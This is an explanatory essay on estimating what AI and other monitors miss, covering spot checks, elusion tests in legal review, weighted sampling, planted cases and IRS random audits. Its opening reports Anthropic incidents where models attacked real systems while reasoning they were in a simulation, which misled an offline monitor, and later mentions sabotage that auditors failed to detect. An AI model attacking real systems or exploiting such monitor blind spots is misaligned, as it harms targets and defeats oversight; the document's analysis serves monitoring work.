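Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Its new offline monitors would have missed the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to rate the incident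 as if nothing real was at stake. The incident had gone unscored, and full coverage by the offline monitor would still have given it a low score.

Seeing an agent's reasoning usually helps a monitor, but here it made the monitor worse. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. This suggests running a second monitor that sees the agent's actions and their results, but not its explanation. Such a monitor might have caught this case, though it would probably miss others in which the reasoning reveals the problem.

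Even a correct flag might not have reached a person. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the August report, the second-stage filter on Anthropic's internal monitoring reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and says it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. Newer models behave better but still need monitoring. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

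Models can also cause harm when their internet access is intentional. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing their normal safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on its own initiative. A sealed environment would have prevented this, but some evaluations need the internet. In those, the developer depends on a monitor to detect the harm.

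The distinction between configuration and scoring is also blurry, because someone decided which traffic to monitor. Anthropic writes that a test environment containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and that it needs to change how it thinks about such environments. In effect, Anthropic had given a whole category of transcripts a single low risk score, which was wrong.

None of the known incidents involved a transcript that a monitor had read at the time and scored as safe. This doesn't show that such misses are rare. Anthropic found its break-ins by looking for internet access, and it found the deleted jobs because people noticed they were gone. Neither method would have uncovered sabotage that a monitor had scored as harmless if the sabotage needed no internet access and broke nothing obvious.

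## What spot checks of low-scored cases can prove

Nobody found the incidents above by reading a random sample of transcripts that a monitor had cleared. Such a spot check could in principle find sabotage that left no web address and broke nothing obvious, because it doesn't depend on an accurate score or on anyone guessing what the harm looks like. But most spot checks of low-scored cases find nothing, and people tend to conclude too much from that.

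### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the elusion rate is p, and staff read n cases drawn at random from the low-score bin. Each case has a 1 − p chance of being harmless, so the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest elusion rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
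3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If n randomly chosen low-scored cases contain no harm, then with 95 percent confidence the elusion rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Cook (2010) derives it in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. The statistician Hanley set it out in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to learn it so that they don't assume a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

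In the million-case example, staff found 800 harmful cases and left 990,000 unread. The table shows what a clean sample of the unread cases would prove. The last column uses the true number of misses, 200, which the organisation doesn't know.

| Cases sampled, all harmless | Highest elusion rate | Most misses | Lowest recall | Chance of a clean sample if there are 200 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
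| 500 | 0.6% | 5,940 | 12% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,485 | 35% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 297 | 73% | 13% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 59 | 93% | Less than 0.01% |

A clean sample of 500 is nearly useless here, because it would occur 90 percent of the time with 200 misses in the bin and 36 percent of the time with 2,000. A clean sample of 10,000 would be much better evidence, but the organisation probably won't get one, because a sample that size would contain two of the 200 misses on average. If staff find two, their best estimate is 198 misses, and the 95 percent upper limit rises to about 623, which means recall could be as low as 56 percent. Staff would have to read about 14,800 cases to have a 95 percent chance of coming across at least one of the 200.

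Small samples work well when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors check whether people at an AI company understand the research its AI systems produce. If a quarter of audits would end in failure, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Staff would need to review about 22,800 cases to have the same chance of finding at least one of the 200 misses.

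The rule gives an upper limit, which is a poor basis for planning. An organisation that hired enough staff to deal with 5,940 misses after a clean sample of 500 would be preparing for something close to the worst case. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that using such a cautious limit in later decisions can backfire. They prefer a Bayesian estimate that combines the sample with whatever else is known. If staff had read 9,500 similar cases last year and found no harm, for example, this year's clean 500 would bring the total to 10,000 and the limit down to 0.03 percent. Combining the samples is reasonable only if last year's cases were similar to this year's, and a new kind of harm would break that assumption without showing up in the old sample.

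Even a very large clean sample of the low-score bin reveals nothing about unscored cases, such as Anthropic's unlogged subagents.

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers routinely run spot checks of this kind, called elusion tests. Relativity's software, for example, reports the elusion rate among its standard validation statistics. In a large American lawsuit, each side searches its own documents and must hand over those relevant to the other side's requests. The elusion test is supposed to reassure the other side that the search found enough.

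Francis (2021), in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, explains how the test works. The case concerned an alleged conspiracy to raise the price of chemicals used in polyurethane foam. The companies had collected more than 10 million documents, and the court appointed Francis to advise it on how they should search them. They proposed to do the following after their ranking software and reviewers had finished:

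1. Draw a random sample from the documents nobody had read. The companies wanted a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents.
2. Have reviewers count the relevant ones.
3. Multiply the share that is relevant by the number of unread documents, to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed (E).
4. Divide the number of relevant documents found (R) by R + E. The result is the estimated recall.

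In Francis's example, reviewers have found 2,100 relevant documents and left 30,000 unread. If 5 percent of the sample is relevant, about 1,500 of the unread documents are relevant, and recall is 2,100 / 3,600, or 58 percent. The companies were aiming for 70 percent, so they would go back and read more.

A sample can leave a wide range of estimates for how much was missed. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* defends fairly small samples with an example in which reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. This implies that the search missed between 60 and 810 relevant documents. The article puts recall, the share of relevant documents found, at 83 to 99 percent and describes that as more than adequate. Those percentages imply that the search had already found about 4,000 relevant documents. If it had found only 400, the same sample result would put recall between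 33 and 87 percent.

Critics of the test are more worried about the problem that the Redgrave study exposed, which is that reviewers may have wrongly rejected relevant documents. The ACEDS critique of elusion testing gives an invented collection of 5 million documents in which an expert checks samples from three groups:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
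| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last row and the reviewers' own count, so it gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76 percent. Using all three rows gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37 percent. The example is harsh, because 40 percent of the documents that reviewers marked irrelevant are actually relevant. But the critique also cites a 2024 study by Grossman, Cormack and three colleagues. In the real review they studied, the elusion method gave recalls of 94, 91 and 40 percent, compared with 65, 55 and 24 percent from the fuller method.

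Francis rejected the companies' plan partly because it tested only one stage. They planned to run a keyword search before the ranking software, and an elusion test of the documents the software left out would not count any that the keyword search had already discarded. Because losses compound across stages, a company could meet its 70 percent target on that test after handing over less than half of the relevant documents. The other side had proposed that an expert review a sample of 5,000 documents from four groups, including the keyword discards, without knowing which group each came from.

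Francis also thought the companies should look at the last few batches of documents. If those were trivial, there was little reason to go on, but if they included important evidence, reviewers should continue. This is a sensible use of the ranking, but like a bank's below-threshold testing, it checks only the cases nearest the cut-off.

He did not impose the other side's plan either, because American courts generally let the side that owns the documents choose its method as long as the method is reasonable. But more recently, in lawsuits over insulin prices and over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, courts refused to accept an elusion test alone and ordered samples from all three groups in the table. The judge in the insulin case was reluctant to dictate a method but thought the elusion test could produce unreliable estimates of recall.

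A random sample also can't show which documents were missed. The law firm Sidley describes a case in which an elusion sample of 2,397 documents contained two relevant ones. The other side then asked for one extra search of the unread documents, which returned 28 documents, all of them relevant. The two results are consistent, because a rate of 2 in 2,397 would mean about 83 relevant documents in every 100,000 unread ones, and a well-chosen search can find a cluster of them. An organisation that suspects a particular kind of miss should therefore search for it directly, and use the random sample to estimate how much it has missed overall.

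### Weighted samples

In the insulin and Uber cases, the courts ordered stratified samples. YouTube also uses this method, sampling views by risk group. It lets an organisation read more cases from the part of the low-score bin where misses seem more likely, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards.

The correction is the reweighting described earlier, based on each case's inclusion probability, the chance it had of entering the sample. It works here because a spot check gives every unread case a small but known chance of review. Suppose the organisation splits its 990,000 unread cases into two bands by score and reads 5,000 from each:

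| Band | Cases | Read | Each case read stands for | Harmful cases found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 5,000 | 18 | 8 | 144 |
| The rest | 900,000 | 5,000 | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| Total | 990,000 | 10,000 | | 9 | 324 |

Someone who forgot the weights would multiply 9 in 10,000 by 990,000 and announce 891 misses.

The single harmful case in the lower band accounts for more than half of the estimate. Without it, the total would have been 144. Stratifying makes the estimate steadier on average. If 150 of the 200 misses are in the upper band, the typical error of this design is about 108 misses, compared with 141 for a simple random sample of 10,000. But if all 200 are in the lower band, because they were scored as completely safe, the typical error grows to about 190. The estimate is still right on average, but the organisation has used half its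 reviews on the upper band, which contains no misses.

When the score is good, stratifying a sample by score can make estimates much more precise. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that the Reserve Bank of Australia uses to find paragraphs about topics such as wages in notes of its conversations with firms. Staff split the paragraphs into ten groups by score and drew 60 from each. Stratified and simple random samples both gave an average recall estimate of about 95 percent, the true figure, but stratifying reduced the spread of the estimates from 3.4 to 1.4 percentage points. This was a favourable case because nearly all the paragraphs about wages had high scores.

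*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) studies how to monitor classifiers with very low error rates using few human labels. The method combines stratified sampling with importance sampling, so the chance of selection varies within groups as well as between them. Marsigli proves that under mild conditions the combination beats either technique alone, even with a rough guess about where the errors are, although a very bad guess can cancel much of the benefit.

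Weighting also works on cases that arrive one at a time. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses weighted errors from occasional audits to keep an AI system's error rate close to a target, and proves that this works for the total error rate even when errors are sparse. For rare harms, the total error rate is the wrong target, because a monitor that never flags anything would do well on it. An organisation looking for rare harm needs the false negative rate (one minus recall), which the paper also considers.

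### Having a stronger model re-read the sample

Reading 14,800 cases by hand is expensive, so an organisation may have a stronger AI model re-read the sample, or even the whole bin. Models can be good at this. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that in the Redgrave study of legal review, generative AI found 88 percent of the relevant documents in a set of 45,004, while a 24-person team found 64 percent.

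*MCPHunt* (2026) used a model to check whether its leak detector was missing anything. The benchmark gives AI agents tasks that involve fake passwords and other secrets, and the detector looks for exact copies of those secrets in places where they shouldn't be, so it can't catch a secret that the agent paraphrased or cut up. From the 698 transcripts in which an agent had read something sensitive but the detector had found no risk, the researchers drew 150 at random and had Claude Opus 4.8 read everything the agent had sent out. The model flagged 12 transcripts (8 percent). None of the 12 exposed a complete secret. Four exposed fragments, and eight named the type or location of a secret without giving its value.

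Allowing for the sample size, the rate for all 698 transcripts would be between 4.6 and 12.9 percent, or 32 to 90 transcripts. The researchers note that this range covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the model that did the judging, so they decline to call 8 percent a miss rate.

False alarms are the smaller problem. If the stronger model wrongly flags one harmless case in 1,000, then in a sample of 10,000 from the low-score bin it would flag about 10 harmless cases and up to two real ones. A person could check them all in an afternoon.

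Misses are harder to correct. The harmful cases in the low-score bin are the ones the first model missed, and the second model may miss them too. Suppose the second model detects 90 percent of harmful cases in general but only 30 percent of those the first model missed. It re-reads all 990,000 cases and finds 60 of the 200 misses. The organisation concludes that its recall was 800 / 860, or 93 percent, when it was really 80 percent. Finding those 60 cases is still useful. A developer probably has a figure for the second model's overall accuracy, but that figure doesn't reveal the problem. To measure it, people would have to read a random sample of the cases that both models passed, and the rule of three would apply to that sample as well.

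### Planting test cases

Planting harmful cases and counting how many the pipeline catches takes much less work than randomly sampling unread cases. If the pipeline catches 80 of 100 planted cases, its estimated recall is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 71 to 87 percent. A random sample of unread cases would have to be very large to give such a narrow interval, because almost all of the cases in it would be harmless.

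Planted cases save so much work because staff already know they are harmful. But staff can only plant harms they have thought of. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of crude attacks and 30 percent of subtle ones. If nine in ten planted attacks are crude, the test gives a recall of 84 percent. If half the real attacks are subtle, the true recall is 60 percent. Planting more cases in the same proportions shrinks the margin of error but doesn't reduce this 24-point gap.

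Planted tests are better for comparing monitors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) ran 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 constructed examples, with a harmless counterpart for each piece of misbehaviour. Miss rates varied substantially, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. A developer could use such results to choose a monitor, but not to estimate how much real misbehaviour it would miss.

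The harmless counterparts matter because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every planted case. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran into a related difficulty in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, when they planted errors in sets of accounting documents, had an unfinished AI system process them in 220 runs, and monitored the results. The monitors could not distinguish the sets with planted errors from the clean ones, because the system's parts worked together so badly that the resulting faults obscured the planted errors. If they had looked only at the sets with planted errors, they could have mistaken the many flags for successful detection.

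### Comparing two detection routes

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching some more. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate the total number of harmful cases when there are two ways of finding them, such as a monitor and a separate team of investigators.

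Let N be the unknown number of harmful cases. Route A finds n_A of them, route B finds n_B, and both routes find m of the same ones. If the routes are independent, route A should find the same share of B's cases as it finds of all harmful cases:

m / n_B = n_A / N, so N = n_A × n_B / m.

Statisticians usually prefer Chapman's version, which corrects a bias in small samples:

N = (n_A + 1)(n_B + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

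*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used this formula to check a search for betting markets that mention African or Latin American countries. In a random sample of 2,000 markets on the site Polymarket, a keyword search found 49 and a classifier that judges meaning found 56, with 30 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 57 / 31 − 1, or about 91. The two methods found 75 different markets between them, so they both missed an estimated 16. The method is tempting because it produces this estimate without anyone having to read the other 1,925 markets.

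*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict from incomplete lists, lists the simple formula's assumptions. The set of cases must stay the same between the two searches, cases must be matched correctly across the lists, the searches must be independent, and every case must have the same nonzero chance of being found.

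Harmful cases often don't meet the last two conditions. Suppose 400 of 1,000 harmful cases are so well disguised that neither route can detect them, and each route independently finds half of the other 600.

| | Formula's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | | 300 |
| Found by B | | 300 |
| Found by both | | 150 |
| All harmful cases | 600 | 1,000 |
| Found by neither | 150 | 550 |

The formula gives 300 × 300 / 150 = 600, which is the number of cases the routes could find. The 400 disguised cases don't affect any number in the calculation, so the estimate would still be 600 if there were 40,000 of them.

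A milder overlap has the same effect. If some cases are easy for both routes to find and others hard for both, m is larger than chance would produce, and dividing by a larger m makes N smaller. The researchers who studied the betting markets acknowledge that their two classifiers tend to find the same markets, so 91 is probably too low. Two monitors built on versions of the same AI model would probably have this problem too.

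The formula can also give a number that is far too high. If a platform deletes a post as soon as its software detects it, users never get the chance to report it, so the two routes have almost no cases in common. An organisation should therefore let both routes examine the same cases before it acts on the results of either. When the main worry is shared blind spots, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

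### Reviewers miss more when harm is rare

All of these methods rely at some point on a person recognising harm, and people get worse at this when harm is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect.

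Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before they reported one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. They found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other things. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been no target. It was also larger in smaller studies, so the average may be somewhat inflated.

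Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of searches and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

Most of this research uses pictures, and reading transcripts or bank records is a different task, though there is some evidence on text. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 20, 5 or 1 percent of the emails people sorted were malicious, and it concludes that attackers have the advantage where attacks are infrequent. Almost no experiment has tested a rate as low as that of the bin in the million-case example, where 0.02 percent of cases are harmful. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used rates between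 2 and 5 percent.

This weakens the rule of three. If reviewers recognise only 70 percent of the harmful cases they read, the upper limit has to be divided by 0.7. A clean sample of 10,000 would then be consistent with up to 424 misses in the bin instead of 297. Reviewers also fail for reasons other than rarity. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people could barely tell sabotaged work from honest work after 90 minutes.

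Psychologists have tried many ways to help people detect rare targets, with mostly poor results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down, and only one increased detection. That method inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms.

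Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the task instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one in ten of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra images that all contained a T into 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with hardly any false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, detection rose from 68 to about 76 percent.

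When every added image contained a T, the students got better at finding a T but not an O, and the reverse was also true. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, and did not search more thoroughly. The remedy may also add little where two people already check each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers worked no better than having two people read each scan.

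An organisation can avoid part of the effect by mixing unmarked spot-check cases into the ordinary queue. Reviewers who know that a batch contains only low-scored cases will expect to find nothing, and the ACEDS critique lists this expectation as a source of error in elusion tests. In the million-case example, a separate batch of 10,000 low-scored cases contains about two harmful ones, while a mixed queue of 20,000 contains about 802, or 4 percent. But the ordinary queue had a rate of 8 percent before mixing, so reviewers may miss a few more of the harmful high-scoring cases.

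Staff can measure how often reviewers overlook harm by planting known harmful cases in the sample. If staff add 500 and reviewers recognise 400, finding no harm in the 10,000 real cases still allows for about 371 misses (297 divided by 0.8). The planted cases should be as varied as possible, since Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers trained on one kind of harm will look for that kind first. Even then, the 80 percent success rate applies to harms that somebody thought to plant, and it may be lower for the unfamiliar harms that a random sample is meant to find.

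## Dividing human reviews between high and low scores

Every review of a low-scored case takes time that staff could have spent on a higher-scored one. In the million-case example, staff read the 10,000 cases with the highest scores and find 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Suppose 20 of those 800 are among the 1,000 reviewed cases nearest the threshold. The table compares four ways to spend the same staff time.

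| Policy | How staff spend their time | Harmful cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | The top 10,000 | 800 |
| Fixed random share | The top 9,000, plus 1,000 at random from the rest | About 780 |
| Chance rises with the score | The top 9,000, 1 in 130 of the next 91,000 and 1 in 3,000 of the last 900,000 | About 781 |
| People see every case, with the score as advice | About 18 seconds on each case | Depends on what a person can notice in 18 seconds |

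The third row assumes that 170 of the 220 harmful cases outside the top 9,000 are among the next 91,000. The last row assumes that a full review takes half an hour.

Reviewing only the highest-scoring cases finds the most harm right away. It is the best policy when the organisation has another way to learn about the harm it misses, such as complaints from victims or a large, current random sample.

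Reviewing a fixed random share of cases is better when the main fear is that the score is badly wrong somewhere. It puts about 908 of its 1,000 random reviews into the bottom 900,000 cases, while a policy that makes review more likely as the score rises puts only 300 there. The second policy works better when the score is roughly right, because most misses are then fairly close to the threshold. Having people see every case makes sense only if there are few enough cases for each to get proper attention.

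### Why every case should have some chance of review

The argument against reading only the highest scores has three premises:

1. The score may be wrong about some cases.
2. The organisation can't learn about those errors without reading cases that scored low.
3. People who want to avoid review may work out which cases score low and make theirs look similar.

It concludes that every case should have some chance of review, however low its score.

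The hospital score that ranked sick patients too low makes the first premise hard to dispute. The second is true of harms that stay hidden unless someone looks for them, but much card fraud comes to light without a search. Together, these premises justify sampling low-scoring cases from time to time, though an organisation could pause if nothing had changed since the last sample. The third premise is a reason to keep sampling and to make the selection unpredictable, but only where somebody is trying to get a case through. It doesn't apply to an importer who doesn't know that the cinnamon contains lead.

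Each random review replaces one that was more likely to find a harmful case. In the example, doing 1,000 random reviews means giving up about 20 finds. Applying the 8 percent precision to all 1,000 would overestimate the loss at 80, because staff give up the reviews nearest the threshold, where harmful cases are rarer.

Missing 20 more harmful cases is still a loss, and the organisation may get little in return. If 220 of the 991,000 cases outside the 9,000 highest-scoring cases are harmful, 1,000 random reviews have only about a 20 percent chance of finding even one. If a new kind of harm had put 20,000 harmful cases there, the same reviews would find about 20. A small random share of reviews is therefore useful for detecting large failures of the score but poorly suited to tracking small ones.

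Random checks can also be far more frequent than learning requires. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* describes police officers who frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40 percent of the time. If they had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they would have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks. This is a good argument for concentrating on high scores, but a force that stopped frisking low-risk people altogether would gradually lose the evidence for its policy.

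### Random audits at the Internal Revenue Service

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has chosen some of its audits at random for decades. It chooses most audits because something about the return suggests an error, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample of taxpayers, stratified by income and by the tax credits they claim, and checks each return almost line by line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) puts the sample at about 15,000 returns a year and falling. For the 2014 tax year, the sample made up about 2 percent of all audited returns.

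The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. It also trains one of its main risk scores on the results of these random audits, leaving out the results of its targeted audits. This protects the score from the feedback loops that affect predictive policing.

A random tax audit puts a heavy burden on someone who may have done nothing wrong, unlike a spot check of parcels or bank transfers. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), from an independent office within the IRS, calls the taxpayers selected for these audits "guinea pigs". Many pay a professional to represent them, all have to gather documents and live with the stress, and the law gives them no compensation.

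Complaints about this burden stopped an earlier version of the programme. After a congressional hearing in 1995, a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for people who went through a random audit. Congress did not adopt it, and the IRS came under pressure to end the audits instead. Without them, it could not update its selection formulas. The National Taxpayer Advocate believes that pointless audits of honest taxpayers probably increased as a result, and that audit revenue fell. The IRS brought random audits back about a decade later.

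At the end of 2025, the Advocate said the random audits continue every year. She recommended paying people whose audit finds no error, and considering whether to waive any tax, interest and penalties that a random audit uncovers, except in cases of fraud. A waiver might also improve the data, because people would have less reason to hide things from the auditor.

The IRS's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in the 2024 fiscal year to 17,517 in January 2026, according to CFO Brew, which cites the Treasury's inspector general. New audits of individuals fell by 30 percent between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Cuts like these raise the cost of each random audit in lost revenue, because a smaller staff has already dropped its least productive targeted audits, and the next one it gives up for a random audit would have found more money. The loss can be large. *A Welfare Analysis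 of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes.

### Combining revenue with measurement

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both collect revenue and measure the tax gap. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, is a version of the policy with rising chances:

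1. A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions.
3. It picks a group at random, favouring groups with larger predictions, and then picks a return at random from that group. An adjustable setting controls how strongly it favours the larger predictions.
4. After the audits, it reweights the results, as in the weighted samples described earlier.

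The researchers tested the method on random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they already knew the results. Each year, a policy could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000. They repeated the test on 20 subsets of the data.

| Policy | Unpaid tax found | Bias in estimated average underpayment | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
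| Mostly highest, about a tenth random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Audits under the first three policies found similar amounts of tax, with differences within the margin of error. Choosing every audit at random would have lost about 70 percent of the revenue. Giving every return some chance of an audit cost very little by comparison.

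The best policy for measurement depends on what the IRS needs. Adaptive Bin Sampling is right on average, but its individual estimates vary widely. Its typical error, which combines bias and spread, is about 31 percent, compared with roughly 19 percent for the policy that selects only the highest predictions and 10 percent for the policy with a random tenth. Henderson and colleagues still prefer their method for many public uses because it guarantees an unbiased estimate. The other two estimates rely on a model, and an agency using either would not know how large the bias was in a given year.

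The test makes the highest-predictions policy look better than it would in practice. All the policies audited at random for the first two years, so the model started with data from every part of the population. Tax errors are also common. Nearly half of the purely random audits found at least $200, so even a few dozen of them give the model useful data, which would not be true of a rare harm.

### What random audits revealed about the score's target

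Random audits can also show that a score is designed to predict the wrong thing. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't collect data on race, so the paper inferred race from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against records of self-reported race.

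Much of the gap was among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a payment for low-paid workers. Targeted audits couldn't explain it because they have selective labels. The researchers therefore used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways the IRS could choose which claimants to audit, keeping the number of audits the same.

| How the audits are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment per chosen return |
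|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

The IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants looked for people who claimed credits they were not entitled to, often because a child did not qualify. But the claimants who underpaid the most had usually hidden business income, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Hiding income can lead to a larger underpayment than overclaiming a credit, because the overclaim can't exceed the maximum credit. A score that predicts overclaims will therefore rank some of the largest underpayments too low, much as the hospital's cost score ranked sick patients too low.

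Elzayn and colleagues had to build their own models for the simulation because the details of the IRS's selection process are confidential. Choosing which kind of error to pursue is also partly a policy decision, and audits of business income cost more. But the random audits let the researchers estimate what the IRS gave up by making that choice. Audits that check only whether a child qualifies would not have uncovered the business income.

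### Whether a small chance of review deters anyone

The third premise is that people adapt to a region they know to be safe. The best evidence comes from a Danish experiment reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), which used a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the others. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

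Evasion was close to zero for income that someone else, such as an employer, had already reported to the authority, but substantial for income that people reported themselves. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that others had reported. People therefore seem to respond to the chance of review mainly where the authority has no other way to catch them, and a blind spot would do the most damage in those same cases.

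The experiment does not show that a tiny chance of review deters people, because a letter threatening an audit makes one seem much more likely than a standing chance of 1 in 1,000. Suppose a person gains G if nobody reviews the case and loses L if somebody does. With a chance of review p, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain only if p × L > (1 − p) × G. At 1 in 1,000, L has to be more than 999 times G. Few penalties are that severe, so reviewing a small random share of cases does little to deter a calculating person from a single act. It is more of a threat to someone who repeats the act many times.

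Whether a review deters people also depends on how it is done. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) finds that face-to-face audits generally make people report more honestly afterwards, while audits by mail sometimes make them report less honestly. The IRS did about 70 percent of its audits by mail in recent years. An organisation that makes its random reviews cheap enough to do in large numbers can't assume they will deter anyone.

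Secrecy is an alternative to random review, and the IRS keeps its selection rules confidential partly so that taxpayers can't manipulate them. But people who submit many cases can learn from which ones get through, and insiders may already know the rules. Random review still works when everyone knows about it.

### The square-root rule

In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press worked out how steeply the chance of review should rise with risk in one situation. Staff are looking for one offender in a large population, as at an airport, and they keep no record of whom they have already checked, so they may check the same innocent person many times.

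Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling*, a blog post on the result, gives a short derivation:

1. Person i is the offender with probability pᵢ, and each check selects person i with probability qᵢ.
2. If person j is the offender, it takes 1/qⱼ checks on average to reach them.
3. Nobody knows who the offender is, so the expected number of checks is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over everyone.
4. The selection probabilities must add up to 1. Under that constraint, the sum is smallest when pᵢ/qᵢ² is the same for everyone, which means that qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ.

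Someone whose risk is 100 times another person's should therefore get 10 times as many checks. Checking people in direct proportion to their risk is no better than ignoring risk altogether. If qᵢ = pᵢ, every term in the sum is 1, and the expected number of checks equals the size of the population. Staff save time by reaching likely offenders sooner, but they lose it by checking the same innocent people again.

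Take a population of 10,000 in which 100 people are each 100 times as suspect as the rest.

| Method | Expected checks to find the offender |
|---|---|
| Random, with repeats | 10,000 |
| In proportion to risk, with repeats | 10,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk, with repeats | About 5,970 |
| Once each, from highest risk to lowest | About 2,540 |

The last row shows why the rule doesn't apply to an ordinary review queue. An organisation that records which cases it has read never has to read a harmless one twice, so the fastest way to find the offender is to start with the highest score and work down. Press makes the same comparison and notes that the gap narrows when staff may fail to recognise the offender, because even the best ordered search then has to recheck people.

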